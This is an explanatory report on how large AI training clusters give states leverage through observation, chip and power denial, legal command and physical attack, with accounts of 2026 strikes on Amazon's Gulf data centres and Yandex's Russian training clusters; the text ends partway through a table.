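# Large AI computing clusters as points of state control and attack

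## What a training cluster needs that a home computer does not

A training cluster is a set of thousands of AI chips joined by links fast enough for the chips to train one model together. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, keep these clusters in data centres, which are buildings or campuses that supply computers with power, cooling and network connections. A data centre may hold a training cluster, ordinary cloud services such as storage and web hosting, or both. The largest AI sites can now draw as much power as a big city uses. They are in fixed locations, and only a handful of firms can make the chips inside them.

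These facts give governments leverage over AI that they lack over most other software. A state can watch a site by satellite, withhold chips or electricity, give orders to the company that owns the site, or attack it. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026, Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Ukraine struck training clusters of the Russian technology company Yandex. How much of this leverage rests on military strength, and how much would remain if developers spread training over many small sites, depends first on how training works and what it consumes.

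### Why the chips must exchange results

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, which are close to random at the start of training. The cluster takes a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and uses the current weights to predict each next token. It compares the predictions with the real text and calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced the error. Then it makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or months.

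One chip cannot do the job, most plainly because it has too little memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). NVIDIA, an American company, lists its widely used H100 AI chip as having 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them and leave no memory for the computation. Engineers therefore cut the model into slices, one per chip. The output of one slice is the input of the next, so data crosses from chip to chip many times within a single cycle.

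The other reason for using so many chips is speed. A single group of chips holding one copy of the model would take decades to finish a frontier run, so engineers set up many copies and feed each one different text. Each copy then arrives at different corrections, and unless the cluster averages them, the copies drift apart into many poorly trained models instead of one good one. In ordinary training the averaging happens after every cycle, and no copy can start the next cycle until it is done. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a variant in which each copy works alone for a set number of cycles before the averaging. Averaging every fifty cycles cuts the traffic to one fiftieth, but the model gains somewhat less from each cycle. Low-communication training builds on that tradeoff. Most frontier developers have so far preferred to pay for fast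 links and keep the chips together, which also lets one maintenance crew look after all the hardware and makes the run more resilient when a chip fails.

### Chips, links, power, cooling and land

A training cluster's first requirement is AI chips, because nothing can substitute for them. One such chip, the H100, draws up to 700 watts. A server with eight H100s and the processors, memory and fans they need draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024).

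Chips exchange results over links called the interconnect, both within and between servers. NVIDIA lists the H100's direct chip-to-chip link within a server at 900 GB per second. Rahman puts the standard between servers in modern data centres at 400 gigabits per second or more. He assumes a household connection of 100 megabits per second, which is 1/4,000 of the data-centre minimum.

Electricity is where the scale shows. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, had three sites at the top in November 2026:

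- New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW);
- Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, at about 946 MW;
- Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at about 824 MW.

The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The cluster figures are estimates of the capacity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI expects four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the top three is far from certain, but the order of magnitude is reliable. Larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, and New Carlisle about 1,925 MW the same year.

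Practically all of that electricity ends up as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Epoch AI estimates a site's peak demand by multiplying the hardware's power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about the site. The lower factor gives about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle. The cooling equipment also reveals a site because it is visible in satellite pictures. Epoch AI uses it to estimate a building's power when it does not know how many chips the building contains.

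A training cluster needs a site that cannot be moved, which matters more than the area it covers. Sastry and colleagues describe buildings the size of several football fields, which is large but not unusual for industry. A site also needs building permits and a grid connection, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts its cost at tens of billions of dollars. Even so, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting the chips can take as long. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

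Few kinds of heavy infrastructure have grown as fast as these sites. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in "H100 equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would supply the same arithmetic. The largest site had a capacity of 100,000 in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. The record doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. That estimate is fitted to only ten data points, and simulations with realistic errors gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in the summer of 2026 and no site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027.

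A data centre with a million H100 equivalents may not be a single training cluster, because its owner can divide it among many jobs and customers. A developer can also network several campuses into one cluster, but this is uncommon and has so far worked only below the frontier. The giant sites hold a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered about 26% of global AI computing capacity in March 2026, or 5.2 million H100 equivalents out of some 20 million sold. The rest is mostly in sites that are smaller or harder to find.

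### A worked example

The example in this section is a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the record size in September 2024. FLOP measures the size of a run in arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s is the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second.

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. According to the company's datasheet, this figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers set to zero, and the speed is half as high without it. That leaves about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 10²⁰ for the cluster. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of the maximum, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

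At 10.2 kilowatts each, 12,500 servers draw 127.5 MW. Network switches and storage add about a tenth, bringing the hardware's draw to roughly 140 MW, and cooling would raise the site's peak demand to between 170 and 200 MW. Over the run, the hardware consumes up to half a terawatt-hour. A site with a million H100 equivalents would complete the run in about two weeks if it ran only this job at the same utilisation.

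For NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format without sparsity. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Full Specs* gives 165.2 trillion for the previous top model. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, which makes the card look faster than an H100, but that figure is for a much coarser 4-bit format, again with sparsity.

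| | H100 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit, without sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | about 990 | 165.2 | 209.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 24 | 32 |
| Maximum power per card (watts) | 700 | 450 | 575 |
| Cards needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 100,000 | about 605,000 | about 477,000 |
| Power for the cards alone (MW) | 70 | 272 | 274 |

Matching the cluster's arithmetic takes roughly 500,000 to 600,000 high-end gaming cards and about four times the electricity. Neither number is prohibitive in itself. With one card per home, the extra electricity would hardly be noticeable on any one household's bill, since a computer with such a card uses about as much as a small electric heater.

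The main obstacle is the connection between the homes. Sending one full copy of the trillion-weight model, 2 TB, over a home line of 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Between two servers in a data centre, the same transfer takes 40 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link, and a cluster has thousands of such links working at once. If the run processes 60 million tokens per cycle, each cycle lasts nine seconds on the H100 cluster, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The run then consists of about 1.4 million cycles, and would take some 700 years if each cycle ended with a 4.4-hour transfer. The homes would have enough computing power but would spend more than 99.9% of the time waiting for data. No home could hold a copy of the model anyway, because the weights would fill more than 60 of the newer cards. Anyone who wants to train on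 scattered hardware has to shrink the model, send much less data, or send it much less often.

### Four properties, and which of them a gaming card shares

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is better suited to regulation than the other ingredients of AI because it can be detected, withheld from users and measured, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate computing power "high" on all four properties and do not rate data, algorithms or human talent "high" on any of them.

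A large cluster can be detected because a facility that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines, cooling plant and permits. But Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building. They also note that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, so finding one does not show what it is running. Measuring its power use is not conclusive either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulation or financial modelling can show the same sustained load, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting AI training from power use. Software that also monitors network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only with the operator's cooperation.

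A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever has one can unplug it, and while one customer is using a chip, another cannot. Published algorithms are not, because anyone can copy them. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed for this reason.

Computing power can be measured because inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed. This makes it possible to require reporting above a set number of operations. No comparable measure exists for the skill of a research team. The supply of advanced AI chips is also extremely concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

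Consumer hardware has the last of these properties but lacks most of the others. NVIDIA designs both gaming cards and the H100, so a government with power over NVIDIA could in principle restrict both. But a single gaming computer is undetectable among millions like it. A government can deny someone a card only before it is sold, because shops sell to anyone and no provider controls the owner's access afterwards. The American export rules of 2022 explicitly exempted consumer-grade chips. The speed of each card is public, but nobody keeps a register of who owns how many. A state could slow the flow of new cards but would still have no practical way to reach those already in people's homes.

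### Observe, deny, command, destroy

A state can do four different things to a cluster, and they call for very different kinds of power.

Observing a training cluster takes fewer resources than controlling or attacking it. Epoch AI, a small civilian organisation, tracks the world's largest AI sites with commercial satellite pictures, building permits, company announcements and, occasionally, drone or thermal images. A government with its own satellites and spies can do better. An outside observer can learn a site's location, size and rate of growth, but not which model a company is training there, for whom, or how far the run has got.

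Denial means withholding something that the cluster needs. The state that controls the supply of chips can withhold them from abroad, and the state that hosts the site can withhold electricity or building permits. Withholding chips works slowly and mainly affects future capacity, since chips already delivered keep running. Cutting off electricity works at once, but only the state that controls the grid can order it.

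Command means giving the owner a legal order to report a run, admit inspectors, refuse a customer or stop. It is the only one of the four that lets a state control what happens inside the building without force, and the order can be as specific as the law allows. The state needs jurisdiction over a company involved, and often several states have it. Epoch AI's data list Stargate UAE, a site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42 and used by OpenAI. The Emirates can command the owner, while the United States can command the user and also decides whether the chips may be exported to the Gulf.

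A state that cannot get the consent of the owner, the host or the supplier can still destroy the cluster with missiles, drones or sabotage. A training cluster is a convenient target in that it is large, fixed and publicly mapped. But destroying it requires weapons or agents that can reach the site, invites retaliation, and cannot be undone if the intelligence was wrong. A mistaken order to halt a training run, by comparison, wastes some weeks of computing.

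Only the last of the four depends directly on military strength. The first three depend on satellites, industry and law, and states have very unequal access to these. Most governments can buy satellite pictures, few can cut off a chip supply, and fewer still have jurisdiction over a frontier developer.

### What survives the loss of a building

An attack that destroys a data centre destroys its machines, but the weights can survive if a copy is stored elsewhere. Developers already save the state of a run at intervals because hardware fails, and a copy kept in another city would be safe from an attack on the first site. Copying 2 TB over a 1-gigabit line takes 4.4 hours, which is far too slow for a step in training but fast enough for a backup. If an attack comes on day 100 of a run and the last distant copy dates from day 99, the developer loses one day of training and the use of the cluster.

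The algorithms also survive, in code repositories and in the memories of researchers, most of whom work elsewhere. Even the chips may survive, because an attack that cuts the power supply or wrecks the cooling stops the site but can leave the servers intact. The operator could then repair the site or move the servers to another building.

The delay from an attack therefore depends on what other computing capacity the developer has. Epoch AI's data list Anthropic as a user of six tracked sites, including New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so it would be hard to stop this way. Moving a training run to another site would displace other work and slow progress, but it would not take two years. A developer with a single cluster would have to rebuild, and the time needed would depend mainly on how soon it could get chips. If it can reorder them, the fastest recent construction times suggest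 a delay of one to two years. If export controls bar it from buying replacements, the delay could be much longer, so bombing a cluster does more damage to a country that is already denied chips.

### Running a finished model

Running a finished model, or inference, is less demanding than training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, in line with the 25 H100s needed to hold the weights in the example. Those chips still need fast links between them. Separate copies don't need to exchange data, so a company can place them in different cities or countries and lose only a fraction of its service when one site fails.

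Inference takes up most of the world's AI computing because so many people use the models. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that it made up 90% of its machine-learning work, in figures from around 2021. But the work is easy to divide among separate machines, and some of it is moving out of data centres. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers now compress useful abilities into models small enough for consumer hardware, and how a model can gain ability after training by using more computation on each answer. Laws that count only the operations in the training run do not account for either development.

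A state thus has the most control over a cluster before a training run ends. Once the weights exist, their owner can restore them from a backup if the data centre is attacked, and a thief needs only a few dozen chips to run a stolen copy. But serving the model to millions of people still takes thousands of AI chips in data centres, with power contracts and cooling plant that a government can find.

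## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026

In March 2026 Iran struck data centres in the Gulf run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computers, storage and databases. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, this was the first time a state had used weapons against a public cloud company's data centres. The sites ran general cloud services, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model in them, but they had the same physical weaknesses as a training cluster.

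### The strikes of March 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. Besides the bases, Iran targeted airports, hotels, and oil and gas infrastructure, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. On Sunday 1 March, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain.

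The exact times of the strikes are uncertain. RUSI reports that the drones, Iranian Shaheds, arrived before sunrise on Sunday. However, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status page for users of Alkira's network service, gives Amazon's starting time for the first fault in the Emirates as 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:51 p.m. in the UAE. The early hour may therefore be a Pacific time mistaken for local time. The trouble in Bahrain seems to have begun on Monday, based on the copy of AWS's status feed on Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. AWS at first described a "localized power issue". According to The Stack, it confirmed that drones had caused the disruption nearly 36 hours after first reporting it.

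The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missile and drone programmes, claimed responsibility. It said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because of Amazon's ties to American military operations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. Amazon says a drone struck "in close proximity" to the building, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. These accounts could all be true if the IRGC aimed at the building and missed, or if air defences brought the drone down short of it. The IRGC may also have taken credit for an accident.

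There is less doubt that the two direct hits in the UAE were deliberate. RUSI considers this highly likely because Iran had struck other places in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a Shahed drone is quite capable of hitting something as big as a data centre.

### How the damage spread

The drones damaged the buildings and cut power to the servers, and debris started fires. Local fire departments shut off both the power and the generators while they fought the fires, so the sites lost the backup that normally protects a data centre when the grid fails. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. AWS said that in Bahrain it had to repair cooling and power systems and check that the building was safe for staff before it could restart anything.

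The security scholar Andreas Krieg points out in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* that an attacker can disable a data centre without destroying its servers. AWS's sites had guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to protect against intruders on foot.

AWS plans for the loss of a building. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes how the company divides each region into at least three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. A region's zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for customers to keep synchronised copies of their data in several of them. If one data centre fails, others take over its work, usually without customers noticing.

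The strikes impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the damaged zones.

Spare zones work well against independent faults. If each of two zones had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given month, both would fail in the same month about once in 10,000 months. That calculation does not hold in a war, because an enemy whose drones can reach one zone can usually reach another nearby. AWS later wrote that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

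About 60 AWS services in the region were down or unreliable, including rented servers, file storage and databases, on which many other services run. The control panel through which customers manage their systems also had errors while they needed it to move their work elsewhere. The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reported effects on businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. According to RUSI, the outage disrupted payments, banking and consumer services. The evidence on banks lacks detail. A Reuters story in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, refers to "some banking operations" and relies on one unnamed person. Few people outside the Gulf would have noticed the outage. Chan contrasts this local disruption with earlier AWS outages, in which software faults took down services around the world.

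### Recovery and permanent loss

On 2 March AWS expected repairs in Bahrain to take "at least a day". By that evening it had warned of a prolonged recovery in both Bahrain and the UAE and urged customers to copy their data to other regions. In the UAE, engineers soon restored part of the storage service. Customers could save new files and read them back, but access to many older files depended on repairs to the damaged buildings.

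In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. AWS told customers to expect several more months of repairs and suspended billing. By the end of that month it had given them credits worth $150 million, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), a Czech report that does not trace the figure to a company document. In early September MongoDB, a database company that runs part of its service on AWS, was still warning customers that their systems in Bahrain were not running and that they could neither move them nor restore them from backups, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

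On 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering all data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS has not published how much data was lost. Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and the company promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, Sentivel still listed both regions as having a major outage.

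Most customers had moved to other regions by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Those in Bahrain had time to move because AWS began advising them to leave when it lost the first zone there in March, and most had left before it lost the second in April. If both zones had gone down on the same day, only customers who already kept copies abroad would have been safe.

### Threats, and which of them Iran carried out

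After the March strikes, Iran threatened many other sites. The best evidence that it carried out a threat concerns Amazon in Bahrain, which it had already attacked.

In March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. A longer list of 18 companies followed on 31 March. Centrum.cz calls all of them American, while UA.News counts 17 American companies and G42, the Emirati owner of Stargate UAE. Days later, the IRGC claimed to have hit an AWS building in Bahrain, and Bahraini authorities reported a fire at a company's facility, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The loss of the second Bahrain zone in April is consistent with that claim, but Amazon said only that the conflict had disrupted the region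 and did not describe an attack.

In April, Iran's armed forces made the threat most relevant to frontier AI, releasing a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the site's supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed it to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Iran did not carry out the threat in the months that followed. *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, published by El Colombiano in October, quotes an executive at a state AI company as saying that work on the site "never stopped".

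The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. It called this a response to American strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain commented at first, and the claim could not be checked independently, according to Altawell (2026) in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. A few days later the IRGC said it had destroyed an Amazon building in Bahrain that collected intelligence for the American military. Newsit's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026) notes that Amazon had not confirmed the earlier hit either. Even if both claims are true, the attacks can have had little further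 effect on customers, because the AWS region there had been offline since April. AWS's September account of the loss mentions only the damage in March and the disruption in April.

In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables in seven Gulf countries if the United States and Israel attacked again. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that no arrangement can permit attacks on Iran's economic lifelines while the infrastructure behind those attacks stays immune. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had plans to hit the cables and would try to prevent repairs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). The worldwide effect could be small, because less than 1% of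 international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz. But the cables matter to anyone who needs to copy data out of the Gulf, as AWS's customers did in March, and copying would be harder if Iran had already cut many of them. As of late October these threats were still conditional on a new attack on Iran.

### The redesign of the UAE's AI campus

Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster with a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW), is the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The full campus would have nearly five times the capacity of the largest AI site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking. G42 leads the project with American partners, under an agreement that gives the UAE access to American AI chips.

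The original plan was a single campus of 26 square kilometres. On 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its six unnamed sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of these underground, and the ones with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and would probably include blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling, which had failed at Amazon's sites.

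Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 told the agency that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review. That is consistent with the sources, two of whom expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection and only the later phases to move. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) likewise found in late October that the first phase was going ahead while the rest existed only as plans. Changing the plan at this stage costs much less than moving finished buildings.

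Dispersal would limit what Iran could destroy with one successful strike, but each site would still be very large. Five equal sites would have 1 GW each, and twenty would have 250 MW each, still more than the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example needs. Underground sites would be better protected against drones, but they would still need cooling equipment at the surface to release heat, and a drone could hit that equipment.

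The electricity supply is another weakness the buildings share. Zanon reports that the campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Spreading the buildings across the country does not protect the power stations that supply them, and Iranian commentators were already naming power grids among the likely targets in a new war.

Zanon also discusses the power and performance penalties of dispersal. These depend on what the sites are for, since distance hampers training models much more than running them. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, a partner in the project, has said the first phase will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. If the later phases serve the same purpose, the UAE can disperse them without losing much.

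### Investment and insurance

The Gulf states had attracted technology companies with cheap energy and a reputation for safety, and the war damaged that reputation. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called it an "economic earthquake" in the region. Companies that rent servers there may now ask for assurances that the outages will not happen again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* argues that none of the large cloud companies can reasonably give them. It also says that insuring such sites has become more expensive, but gives no figure. The threat to cables could also raise costs, since analysts expect higher insurance premiums to complicate wartime repairs.

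Investors did not withdraw en masse after the strikes. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were almost finished by October. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a partnership to use AI in oil production, which the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced on 2 November. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on cables and land connections in the Middle East by 2030. In September, Iraq agreed with the Qatari company Ooredoo to carry Gulf data to Europe across Iraqi territory. AWS has committed to replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE.

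These examples show less confidence than they seem to. The builders of Stargate UAE committed their money before the war, the ADNOC agreement is about using AI and requires no new data centre in the Gulf, and the cable projects are partly a response to the danger. A better test will be whether foreign companies pay for the remaining 4 GW of the campus, and on what terms. RUSI expects the region to remain attractive because it still has cheap energy, state investment funds and a position between Europe and Asia.

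### What Iran gained

RUSI suggests that Iran may have had one or more of three motives for the strikes: to harm the Gulf states and the United States, to disrupt daily life, and to weaken or at least learn about the enemy's military systems.

Iran was most successful at imposing costs. With a few drones it put much of Amazon's capacity in two countries out of use for more than eight months, and it made the UAE reconsider the design of a national project that Iran had not attacked. RUSI adds that hitting American technology companies could also hurt the American stock market, on which President Trump's economic agenda depends, but there is little sign of this. Amazon's shares fell by about 2% after the announcement in September, according to Centrum.cz. The strikes disrupted daily life, but mostly temporarily, because customers moved their systems abroad.

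The strikes' military value is doubtful. The IRGC told state media it wanted to identify the facilities' role in supporting enemy forces. Amazon has cloud contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces, but cloud companies do not disclose where they run a particular customer's work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either military was using these buildings. This uncertainty also matters to the dispute over whether the strikes were lawful.

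Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, believes Iran's later threats were meant to make Gulf governments and company executives fear for their investments and press Trump to avoid a new war. The threats of March and April did not stop the United States from resuming its strikes in July. By October, according to a Guardian report relayed by Ajker Patrika, Trump had backed away from another attack seven times in four months. But Iran was also threatening oil facilities and shipping, and oil had reached $113 a barrel, so data centres were probably a minor consideration for him by comparison.

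Iran had no control over the supply of chips and no legal authority over Amazon, so force was the only one of the four kinds of leverage it could use to stop these sites. It needed only drones that could reach the buildings, not a military as strong as its enemies'. Because the drones had limited range, customers could escape by moving to Europe, Asia or the United States. Moving would be harder for a developer in the middle of a frontier training run.

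## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's training clusters, 2026

Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, runs a search engine, a taxi app, a payment service and a cloud platform, and trains its own language model, YandexGPT. In October 2026, two weeks after Russia began attacking data centres in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's data centres, two of which housed its training clusters. These attacks are better evidence of what force can do to AI training than Iran's strikes on Amazon, which disrupted ordinary cloud services.

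### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Between 23 September and 8 October, Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, striking some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Russian defence ministry claimed the sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Russia was also hitting bridges, petrol stations, railways and warehouses, and many people saw the attacks on data centres as part of a campaign to ruin the Ukrainian economy.

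The strike of 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web host and domain registrar, while its staff were sheltering elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Scientific American* that only about one customer in twenty suffered any disruption, because MiroHost had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian servers. Preparing for an attack was expensive, since the company had in effect doubled its computing capacity, according to its president, Oleksandr Olshansky. Unlike Amazon's spare zones in the Gulf, MiroHost's spare capacity was in other countries.

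A web host can protect itself this way because a website runs equally well from any server that holds a copy of it. A company that trains AI models would need a second set of AI chips, or a reliable way to rent one at short notice. Either option is expensive for any company and especially hard for Yandex, which can no longer buy from the maker of the chips it uses.

### Three nights in October

Ukrainian drones attacked Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7–8 October. Yandex's cloud division reported power problems from about 1:31 a.m., according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. A large fire broke out and the whole site stopped working, but nobody was hurt. The following night, drones hit the company's data centre in Kaluga and knocked out several of its modules. On the night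 of 10–11 October, they hit its data centre in Vladimir, which shut down completely.

Reported dates for the strikes seem to conflict only because the drones came at night. The business daily Vedomosti gives 8, 9 and 11 October, the mornings after the strikes. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) places the third strike "over the weekend", which fits 11 October, a Sunday.

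Reports also differ on how many data centres Yandex has. The company's website lists five, according to the technology news site CNews, while other outlets count six, including two in the Vladimir region. In *Infrastructure updates*, a notice from Yandex's cloud division, Puzyrevskiy announced a new site for 2026 near the existing one in that region, and this is probably the sixth. By either count, Ukraine hit at least half of the company's sites in four days.

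Ukraine's intended target at Sasovo is unclear. The data centre opened in 2014 in former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies Russian defence companies and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The regional government said only that the roof of "one of the enterprises" had caught fire, and Ukraine did not comment at first. The next two strikes also hit Yandex, which makes it less likely that the first did so by accident. By 12 October Kyiv was calling the attacks a response to Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The evidence that Ukraine was aiming at AI in particular is weaker, since Kaluga housed none of the training clusters.

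### Sberbank and VK

Ukraine then attacked other companies' sites. On the night of 13–14 October, drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is building at Balakovo in the Saratov region. Some of the drones struck houses in the town, and the governor preliminarily reported one death, according to CNews. The bank said all its services were working normally, which is not surprising because the site was unfinished. The damage may matter more later. Sberbank designed the site partly for training neural networks, according to the business daily Kommersant, and ServerNews mentions earlier reports that a supercomputer with 3,000 racks was being built there. How long the strike will delay the project is unknown.

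On 18 October drones hit a data centre near St Petersburg owned by VK, the owner of the social network VKontakte. Air defences shot down 126 drones over the surrounding region that night, according to Kommersant's *Дроны атаковали дата-центр VK в Ленинградской области*. VK said its services were available as usual, while Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, claimed to have seriously damaged the site. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) reports that the internet monitor NetBlocks found VK's connectivity at 56% of normal after the attack. VK's statement was therefore probably too optimistic, although the figure does not show what the drones damaged.

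### The outage and the recovery

Yandex's customers could not order taxis, pay in shops or open their stored photographs. Users in Kazakhstan, Serbia and several other countries were also affected. Supermarket and restaurant chains, news sites, St Petersburg's airport and a glucose-monitoring service for people with diabetes had problems as well. When the taxi app had no connection, drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message.

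Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data centre. It regularly practised shutting down a site and shifting its work to the other five, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Like Amazon in the Gulf, it had not prepared for an enemy who could hit one site after another, and it lost two sites and part of a third in four days. On 11 October Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

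Yandex nevertheless recovered much faster than Amazon. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months, and on 19 November it told customers that the cloud was working normally. Amazon's damaged regions in the Gulf were still out of order after eight months. This may be partly because Amazon could move its customers to data centres in other countries. Russian law forbids storing Russians' personal data abroad, so Yandex had to restore its service at home.

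According to Kommersant, Yandex says it cannot recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. The company withdrew its 2026 financial forecast on 29 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

### Three small training clusters

Yandex trains YandexGPT and runs services such as its translator on three supercomputers built from NVIDIA's A100, the AI chip that preceded the H100.

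| | Chervonenkis | Galushkin | Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site before the strikes | Sasovo | Vladimir | Sasovo |
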